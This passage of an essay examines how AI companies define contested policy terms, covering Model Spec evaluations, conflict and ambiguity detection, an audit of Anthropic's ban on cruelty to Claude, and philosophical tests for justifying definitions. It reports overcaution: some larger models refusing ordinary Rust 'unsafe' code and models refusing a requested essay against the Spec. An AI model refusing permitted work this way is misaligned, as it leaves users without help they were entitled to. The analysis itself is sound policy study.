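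Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions the researchers selected. But the first revision changes which responses break the rule. A neutral account of how the Inquisition questioned prisoners does not oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule but not the revised one. Whether a chatbot should condemn an atrocity when explaining it is a moral question, and the revision settled it while appearing only to make the rule clearer. He et al. noticed that this rule's meaning had shifted, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings.

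They acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author wanted, and that they chose the 12 instructions ad hoc. Because Qwen was the only model that judged the rewritten rules, the new wordings may also be clearer to Qwen than to other models or people.

### Tests published in 2026

OpenAI released its own tests in March. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 important clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a rubric that explains what would count as compliance in that case. In one, a developer has told a bot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o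 complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

These scores measure only how well a model follows the Spec. The tests average fewer than three conversations per clause and leave out images, agents and deliberate attempts to trick the model. But the rubrics could help an auditor. If the grader's verdict changes when it is given the rubric as well as the Spec, the rubric may contain a judgement that the Spec doesn't state. Guo and Wolfe mention that rubrics can help check whether models interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended, but leave this for future work.

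Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the Spec's text for conflicting rules. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, grouped related ones and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts. To report one, the model had to describe a situation in which no answer could satisfy both rules and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the model was just given the whole document and asked for conflicts, it reported up to 16, none of which were real.

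One confirmed conflict concerns a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. Under one rule, the model should state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, but under another it should not impose an objective viewpoint on creative work. The first rule could be read as covering questions about slavery and not fiction, which would remove the conflict, so the reviewers also had to interpret the rules. The researchers compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the Spec's ranking resolves other conflicts. This leaves out value judgements in the ranking itself, such as OpenAI's decision to put a user's request for a roast above the policy against abuse.

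In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree when they interpret a policy. They wrote 20 university speech policies and paired each with 20 cases based on real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy, answering separately whether it permitted each case and whether it prohibited it. A rater's score is 1 if they judged that the policy clearly permits the case, 0 if it clearly prohibits it and 0.5 if it does neither. If x is the average score, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which ranges from 0 to 1.

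This formula gives the maximum score of 1 when half the raters are sure that a policy permits a speech and the other half are sure that it doesn't. It also gives 1 when every rater thinks the policy doesn't address the speech. The researchers can separate these two sources of a high score. An auditor should usually start with confident disagreement, because when all the raters are unsure, the policy may only need a clearer sentence.

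Dong and colleagues also used language models as raters. The models' ranking of the policies correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, which is useful for a first pass but too weak to replace people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On 20 policies that the researchers had designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the models' direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. A chatbot asked to check a drafter's definition may therefore rate it as clear only because of how it sounds.

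### What disagreement leaves open

Models can respond differently to a case even when the definition contains no hidden value judgement. As Xie and colleagues point out, OpenAI updates its Spec and its models on different schedules, and models also vary in ability and training. In the stress test, some larger models refused to write "unsafe" code in the programming language Rust, while smaller ones helped. The larger models refused because they misunderstood "unsafe", which is the name of an ordinary feature of Rust. Even when models respond differently to a moral question, the company may already have stated its choice openly but trained them badly.

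Interpreters can agree on how to apply a rule and still be relying on a value judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec told models to present views from any point on a spectrum. Refusing may be the better policy, because the claim is false, but the models had all put accuracy ahead of the user's request, and a search for disagreement would have missed that choice. A precise definition can also hide a value judgement by producing agreement. If a company counts three unwanted messages as harassment, interpreters will agree on which cases qualify, even if some of them think the rule is wrong.

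Models from one company also tend to share biases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing models from different vendors and using their disagreements to find unclear passages instead of taking a vote. This helps, though models from different vendors still learn from much of the same public text.

Drafters can often separate unclear wording from a dispute about values by clarifying the text and asking people again. If informed people still disagree once they know what a rule covers, they are probably disagreeing about what it ought to cover. When OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, some disagreements came from wording that it could clarify. Others became proposals for changing the rules, some of which OpenAI rejected on principle. OpenAI set itself a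 similar standard in its essay on the Model Spec, where it wrote that the document should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

### An audit of the ban on cruelty to Claude

Anthropic forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy defines neither "abusive" nor "cruel", and people use "cruel" in at least two ways.

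Under a victim-based definition, behaviour is cruel if it makes a being suffer without a good enough reason. Under a character-based definition, behaviour is cruel if it expresses enjoyment of suffering or indifference to it, even if nobody suffers. Immanuel Kant's view of cruelty to animals was roughly character-based. He held that people have no direct duties to a dog, but that a man who is cruel to one becomes more callous towards other people.

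Nobody knows whether Claude can suffer, so the victim-based definition needs two columns.

| Case | Victim-based, if Claude can suffer | Victim-based, if it can't | Character-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man insults Claude every evening because he enjoys its apologies | Cruel | Not cruel | Cruel |
| A developer's faulty script sends Claude insults all night without his knowledge | Cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
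| A player spends hours torturing a goblin in a game that Claude narrates | Cruel only if narrating it hurts Claude | Not cruel | Probably cruel |
| A psychologist insults Claude in 1,000 trials to study its replies | Cruel unless the findings justify it | Not cruel | Not cruel |

Some cases are classified the same way even if the value judgement changes. A user who swears once at Claude for deleting a file isn't being cruel in any lasting way, and the word "sustained" in the definition would exclude him anyway.

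The cases whose classification changes show what Anthropic has to decide when writing the clause. It is restricting something an adult does in private that may hurt nobody. It could justify the restriction by the chance that Claude suffers or by an objection to how the adult behaves, and each reason covers different people. If Claude can't suffer and only harm to a victim justifies a restriction, the clause covers nobody.

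The policy's stated purpose, to prevent "real-world harm", fits the victim-based definition better, as do most of the reasons reporters have attributed to the company. When Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations in August 2025, Roth reported in The Verge that the company wanted to protect the models' "potential welfare" and that Claude had shown "apparent distress". After Anthropic announced the new clause in October 2026, a reader-submitted Slashdot summary, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), described the company as acknowledging that there was no evidence Claude can suffer but arguing for precaution. The summary is weak evidence of the company's exact words, but it agrees with Roth's report.

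Anthropic said the ban applies only in extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Taken literally, this exempts a man who insults Claude every evening for fun, since fun is a purpose. Anthropic presumably doesn't count amusement, but reviewers may still disagree about whether a comedian rehearsing insults or a teenager showing off to friends has a good enough purpose.

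Comparing versions of a policy can give another clue. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in the spring that the policy had a section headed "Do Not Create Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content". The clause is now in a section about "Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". "Conduct" suits the new clause better, since insulting Claude in private hardly creates content. It also fits the character-based definition, although the new heading may only reflect the wider range of rules beneath it.

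The clause's meaning matters because users can face consequences for violating it. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Claude mainly enforces the rule by ending the conversation and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for abusing Claude. But the policy's general terms let Anthropic suspend or close an account if it suspects any violation.

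The clause therefore contains one fairly open commitment, to protect Anthropic's models, and another hidden in the word "cruel". Neither the policy nor the reported statements make clear whether treatment can be cruel if it has no possible victim. The answer changes which users break the rule, and people disagree about it on moral grounds.

A version that stated its commitment could be short:

> We prohibit repeatedly abusing our models for amusement or for no reason, as a precaution, because we do not know whether they can suffer. We are not judging your character. You may criticise our models, lose your temper with them, write dark fiction and carry out research or testing, because we think the value of these activities outweighs the risk. Our models will usually respond to abuse by ending the conversation.

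This wording covers the man who enjoys Claude's apologies but not the psychologist or the player with the goblin. It also covers the faulty script, but the developer would normally lose only a conversation he didn't know was happening.

Stating the value judgement openly would give critics something definite to dispute. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocks the idea that there is anyone to hurt, and a reader who agrees could argue that the chance of suffering is too small to justify a rule. Someone who thinks the chance is substantial could object to the exemption for research, or ask why the rule protects only "our models" when a user could have Claude write a script that torments another company's chatbot.

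A drafter who preferred the character-based definition would have to replace the second and third sentences with something like "We do not want people to practise cruelty on our models, whether or not they can suffer." She would then have to give users either evidence that abusing a chatbot makes people crueller to one another or an argument that enjoying the abuse is wrong in itself. She would also have to decide how the policy applies to the goblin.

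## What would justify a contested definition?

A drafter who admits that "cruel" could have been defined differently still has to explain why she chose her definition, and her reasons can be bad even if she states them honestly. AI companies already give reasons for some of their choices. Political philosophers have argued for much longer about which reasons justify imposing a rule on people who disagree with it.

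### The reasons companies give now

In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI describes decisions about what is "helpful and safe" as "inherently value-laden". It adds that smarter models won't change this, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to argue about, and refusals would depend on the model's own judgement. A detailed public rule also helps users tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended.

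These are good reasons to write rules down, but they don't show that any particular rule is right. In one of the essay's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI wants the model to write it without asking him to justify the business. OpenAI's stated reasons are intellectual freedom and not judging users. Yet under its 2025 specification, giving a bomb-builder the volume of a sphere counts as endorsing his plan, even though cigarettes kill far more people than home-made bombs. The most likely reason for the difference is that selling tobacco is legal, but then the tobacco rule depends on deference to the law as well as on freedom.

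OpenAI has also acknowledged a reason that has little to do with users. The 2025 version listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A novelist whose love scene the model refuses can dispute that reason, but she would need a different argument than if she were told the scene would hurt somebody.

The same version promised ChatGPT's users transparency about the important "rules and reasons" behind the model's behaviour, and Mowshowitz found that commitment unchanged in October 2026. But he also noticed that the revision cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious. These cuts were easy to miss because OpenAI said it was retiring most of its detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Someone who shares his view would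 want OpenAI to explain the cut as a change of values.

Anthropic explains less in its usage policy, which it says it has calibrated to strike "an optimal balance" between beneficial uses and potential harms. A balance can be optimal only if someone has decided how much weight to give each side, such as how many harmless love scenes a company should refuse to prevent one person from becoming attached to a chatbot. Anthropic doesn't give its weights or describe how it chose them. For its 2025 revision, it cited user feedback, product changes, regulation and its enforcement priorities. These are reasons for reopening the policy, but they don't explain why Anthropic drew any line where it did.

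Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains much more. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says why it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. It also gives reasons for the few absolute prohibitions it keeps. But it chooses not to define moral words such as "good" and "ethical". Anthropic uses them to mean whatever people normally mean by them, which leaves Claude to settle the borderline cases.

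Under the constitution, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the user's choice if a legal activity endangers only the user. A jockey who read this would expect help with his severe diet, but the usage policy bans requesting "methods for restriction". Anthropic has argued for its general attitude to risk, but it hasn't explained why extreme dieting should be an exception.

### Reasons that opponents could accept

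John Rawls proposed a demanding test in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that when citizens use state power over one another on fundamental matters, they should offer reasons that the others could reasonably accept without adopting a new religion or philosophy. His reason was that citizens of a free society would always disagree about religion and how to live, even if they all reasoned carefully.

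The claim that erotica is sinful fails Rawls's test as a reason for banning it, because that claim has no force for people outside certain faiths. A company could instead say that its age check mistakes one minor in eight for an adult. That reason passes because a priest and an atheist can both see why it matters, even if the atheist still opposes the ban.

Rawls was writing about states. A customer can leave a company far more easily than a citizen can leave a country, so a company owes its customers less than Rawls thought citizens owe one another. But leaving does not help much if the main alternatives have similar rules. Anthropic seems to accept part of Rawls's idea, since it asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave in ways that people with very different worldviews would have reason to welcome.

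The main difficulty is that reasons everyone could accept often don't settle the question. In a footnote on abortion, for example, Rawls listed three values he thought everyone could accept: respect for human life, the continuation of society over time and the equality of women. He wrote that any reasonable balance of them would give women a right to abortion in early pregnancy. Critics pointed out that a person could accept all three values and weigh them differently. Rawls later said the footnote expressed his opinion and was not meant as an argument.

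The clause on body image raises the same difficulty. A wrestling coach and a psychiatrist can agree that eating disorders kill people and that athletes benefit from blunt criticism, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should praise someone's discipline in losing weight. Rawls's defenders can reply that the test still helps rule out bad reasons. But a company that applies it may be left with two or three defensible definitions and will need another way to choose between them.

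### A procedure designed for health insurers

In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how American health insurers could fairly refuse to pay for a treatment when patients and doctors shared no principle for setting priorities. Their work is unusually relevant to AI companies because many of the insurers were private businesses making moral decisions about their customers.

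A well-known case about growth hormone shows how much an insurer's definitions can matter. Two short boys are both expected to grow to 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, while the other has short parents. If the insurer pays only to treat disease, only the first boy gets the hormone, although both face the same future. Some people think this is what insurance is for, and others think it is arbitrary.

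Daniels and Sabin did not try to find the right definition of disease. They proposed four conditions for a fair decision:

1. The insurer publishes its decision and the reasons for it.
2. Fair-minded people would consider the reasons relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. Patients can appeal, and the insurer revises its decisions when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Somebody, such as a regulator, makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

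AI companies partly meet the first condition. Where they publish no reasons, nobody can check whether they meet the second. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals over closed accounts, but these appeals mainly concern whether the customer broke a rule. A landlord who argued that "protected attributes" should not include living on state benefits would be disputing the definition itself. Companies are furthest from meeting the fourth condition, because private policies lack most of the outside checks that apply to public law.

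A fair procedure can still produce a bad definition. The insurer could publish a thoughtful reason for refusing the second boy, hear his parents' appeal and still be wrong. It also saves money by refusing. Daniels and Sabin reply that published reasons build up into something like case law. If the insurer later pays for another healthy child with short parents, the second boy's family can ask what the difference was. Similarly, a campaign volunteer can ask OpenAI why ChatGPT may write a speech for 20 million viewers but not an email to 200 neighbours. This gives a company a reason to be consistent, but only if outsiders can see enough of its decisions to compare them.

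This standard probably fits AI companies better than the others philosophers have proposed, because it was designed for private organisations and doesn't require people to agree about the outcome.

### Two experiments in asking the public

Companies can also ask the people affected by a definition. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI model should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups.

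The result was the 75-principle list that Anthropic did not adopt for Claude. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the company's own list did. In March 2024, Anthropic added only one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it was then using, and credited the experiment. The much longer 2026 constitution has since replaced that document.

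This design reveals little about definitions, because people who define hate very differently can all vote for a rule against hateful answers. The vote will look like agreement, but the cruel joke between friends will be just as hard to classify as it was before.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to the problem because it asked people about cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed requests to which people might reasonably want different answers. Each participant judged between five and 20 requests, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

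The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests that it counted agreement over pairs of responses, in which case 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would give 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where definitions are also disputed.

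OpenAI tried two ways of rewording the Spec to address these gaps. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes herself. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't ask participants to check the final proposals, so nobody knows how many would have recognised their own views in them.

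OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes a change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited people's characteristics to manipulate them. "General" could describe either the subject or the audience. If it described the subject, an essay in favour of a particular candidate might not qualify. The new text resolves the ambiguity by allowing content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever politician or party it concerns.

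OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants favoured allowing political messages tailored to particular readers, and a large share favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI rejected the first because of the danger of large-scale individual targeting and postponed the second until it had better safeguards. The mother campaigning against a school tax therefore got clearer permission to write to everyone, but not to write separately to parents and retired people, which many participants would have allowed.

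The usual complaint about such exercises is that the company, not the people surveyed, has the final say, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out. The company also picks the questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that proposals were less likely to succeed the higher the relevant rule stood in its ranking. OpenAI reasonably defended rejecting popular ideas on the grounds that participants judged single answers without considering wider effects. Participants might have thought differently about erotica if they had known how often age checks fail, but that is also a reason to tell them and ask again.

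A survey can't give a definition the authority of an election, and a majority may know little about how a rule affects a small group, such as people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves. Participation is more useful for finding rival definitions that nobody at the company had considered, and the reasons for them. Expert consultation can do some of this too. Anthropic took comments on its 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, though people disadvantaged by a rule can describe that experience better than either.

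### Letting customers define the words

A company could avoid many of these choices by setting outer limits and letting customers supply their own definitions within them. Policy-as-prompt moderation already works this way. Under OpenAI's October 2026 revision, OpenAI similarly sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America, the model should not infer that preference by guessing what the user wants to hear.

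Letting users choose their own definition is attractive when it affects only the person who chooses it, because users who disagree don't have to persuade each other. A bodybuilder could tell the model that ranking his physique isn't shaming him, and a user recovering from an eating disorder could ask it never to mention her weight.

A user's choice justifies a contested definition less well when someone else is involved. The target of a harassing message has not agreed to the sender's definition of harassment. Users also often live with definitions that developers choose for them. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI said it trusted competition to punish developers who imposed overly restrictive rules. But it also noted that users may not be aware of developers' instructions, which makes it hard for them to compare those rules. Even when users have a choice, many will keep the default. OpenAI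 concedes in its account of its survey that "the defaults of a model are powerful".

Customer choice therefore reduces the number of disputes a company has to settle, but does not eliminate them. The company still needs a reason for each default, though a weaker reason is enough if the user can easily change the setting. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several defaults that reflect different values. It would then have to decide which values deserved a default, much as psychologists have to decide which theories of well-being to test.

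### The case for leaving definitions vague

A company might agree that its definitions involve moral choices and still think it unwise to explain them. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers a strong defence of this attitude. Sunstein observed that people can agree to protect endangered species for different reasons, such as the value of nature for its own sake, ecological stability, or the medicines a rare plant might yield. If they had to agree on a reason first, they might never protect anything. Leaving fundamental reasons unstated also lets the people who lose a case feel that nobody has rejected their whole worldview.

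Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone supports racial equality, for instance, but people disagree about affirmative action. A policy that forbids "hateful behavior" without defining it resembles this kind of agreement. Staff can approve the phrase quickly even if they would argue at length about its definition, and its meaning can develop as society changes.

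This argument is strong against demanding a moral theory from every drafter, but weaker against asking drafters to state what they chose. A company can say that it rejected an exception for erotic chats because its age check is unreliable, without taking a position on whether erotica is good for adults. People with different philosophies could accept that reason, just as they could agree to protect the rare plant.

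A vague word also leaves somebody else to decide what it means. For a law, that is usually a judge, who gives a public ruling, but the meaning of a vague word in an AI company's policy may come from a labelling instruction that customers never see. There is also some evidence that precision helps people agree. OpenAI reported in its March essay that "real consensus is often possible", especially once its staff had written down trade-offs precisely. This evidence is limited, since people who choose to work at the same company probably disagree less than its users do.

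A more practical worry is that people will exploit a precise rule. American accounting rules once allowed a company to keep a partnership's debts off its own books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, designed partnerships around that figure to hide its debts. If a company published its classifier's exact definition of weapon-making instructions, some users would write requests that fell just outside it.

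But this objection is weakest for the most contested definitions. Waldron's violent husband has no legitimate interest in a precise line, but a novelist writing a love scene and a volunteer writing campaign emails do. If they go right up to a published line and stop, they have obeyed the rule. A company can also explain what a rule means without revealing how it detects violations. For example, it could explain its view of reclaimed slurs without publishing the score at which its software blocks them.

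Companies can also argue that they are free to set their own rules and owe nobody an explanation. This argument has had some success in American courts. In 2022 California passed a law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

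The ruling concerned what a government can force a company to publish, so a company can still have good reasons to publish voluntarily. It also weakens any claim that the definitions are purely technical, since X won by arguing that defining hate speech means taking a position. A company that prefers not to sell erotica could say so in a sentence and openly rely on its freedom to choose what it sells.

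Explaining a compromise may also reopen it. Campaigners can demand any rejected definition that a company names, and the people who compromised may have to start again. An organisation that has spent months negotiating its wording on Israel or gender identity might reasonably dread this. Companies would also have a lot of wording to explain, since OpenAI's Model Spec alone contains hundreds of rules. And drafters who know that critics will read their reasons may publish respectable ones instead of the real ones.

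These costs are real, but AI companies already reopen their compromises often. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 and again in October, and Anthropic calls its usage policy a "living document", according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. A written record might even save time, because new staff could read why an old argument ended as it did instead of repeating it. A company can also limit the burden by explaining only the choices that people dispute on moral grounds, setting a date to review each one, and declining to reopen it earlier without new evidence.

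### A disclosure note for one clause

Anthropic's rule against "harmful idealization" of body weight is a good candidate for such a note, because the policy gives no reason for including praise of people's discipline. The note below is therefore invented, and gives reasons that the company could offer for its present wording:

> We do not allow content that presents body weight or shape as a measure of a person's discipline, even if only the user will read it. We considered two narrower rules, one that prohibited only content that treats people as worth less because of their weight, and one that prohibited praise for discipline only in content meant for other people. We chose the broader rule because people with eating disorders often treat hunger as a test of willpower, and our models usually cannot tell whether a user has one. Many people believe that keeping to a weight takes discipline,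 and we are not saying that they are wrong. This rule will sometimes block harmless requests, mostly from athletes, coaches and people who are losing weight for their health. We think a narrower rule would be worse because it would put more people with eating disorders at risk, while most people we wrongly refuse can find encouragement elsewhere. In May 2027, athletes, coaches, doctors and people who have had eating disorders will review the rule by examining 200 requests that we refused. If they judge more than a quarter of them harmless, we will add an exception for sport and medical advice.

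The note is about 200 words long and doesn't help anyone evade the rule, because it doesn't reveal how the company detects violations. The reason it gives would pass Rawls's test, because a wrestling coach can accept that hunger is dangerous for some people without giving up his belief in discipline. He could still reject the conclusion, perhaps by arguing that a wrestler usually mentions his sport, so the model often has better information than the note suggests and the company should add the exception now.

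The note also makes it possible to show that the rule is wrong. If the reviewers found that 80 of the 200 refusals were harmless, the company would have to add the exception or explain why it hadn't kept its commitment. But the sample consists only of refusals, so it can't show how many people with eating disorders received harmful encouragement that the rule failed to stop. A psychiatrist could fairly ask the company to review some of those conversations too, and to explain why it chose a quarter as the limit.
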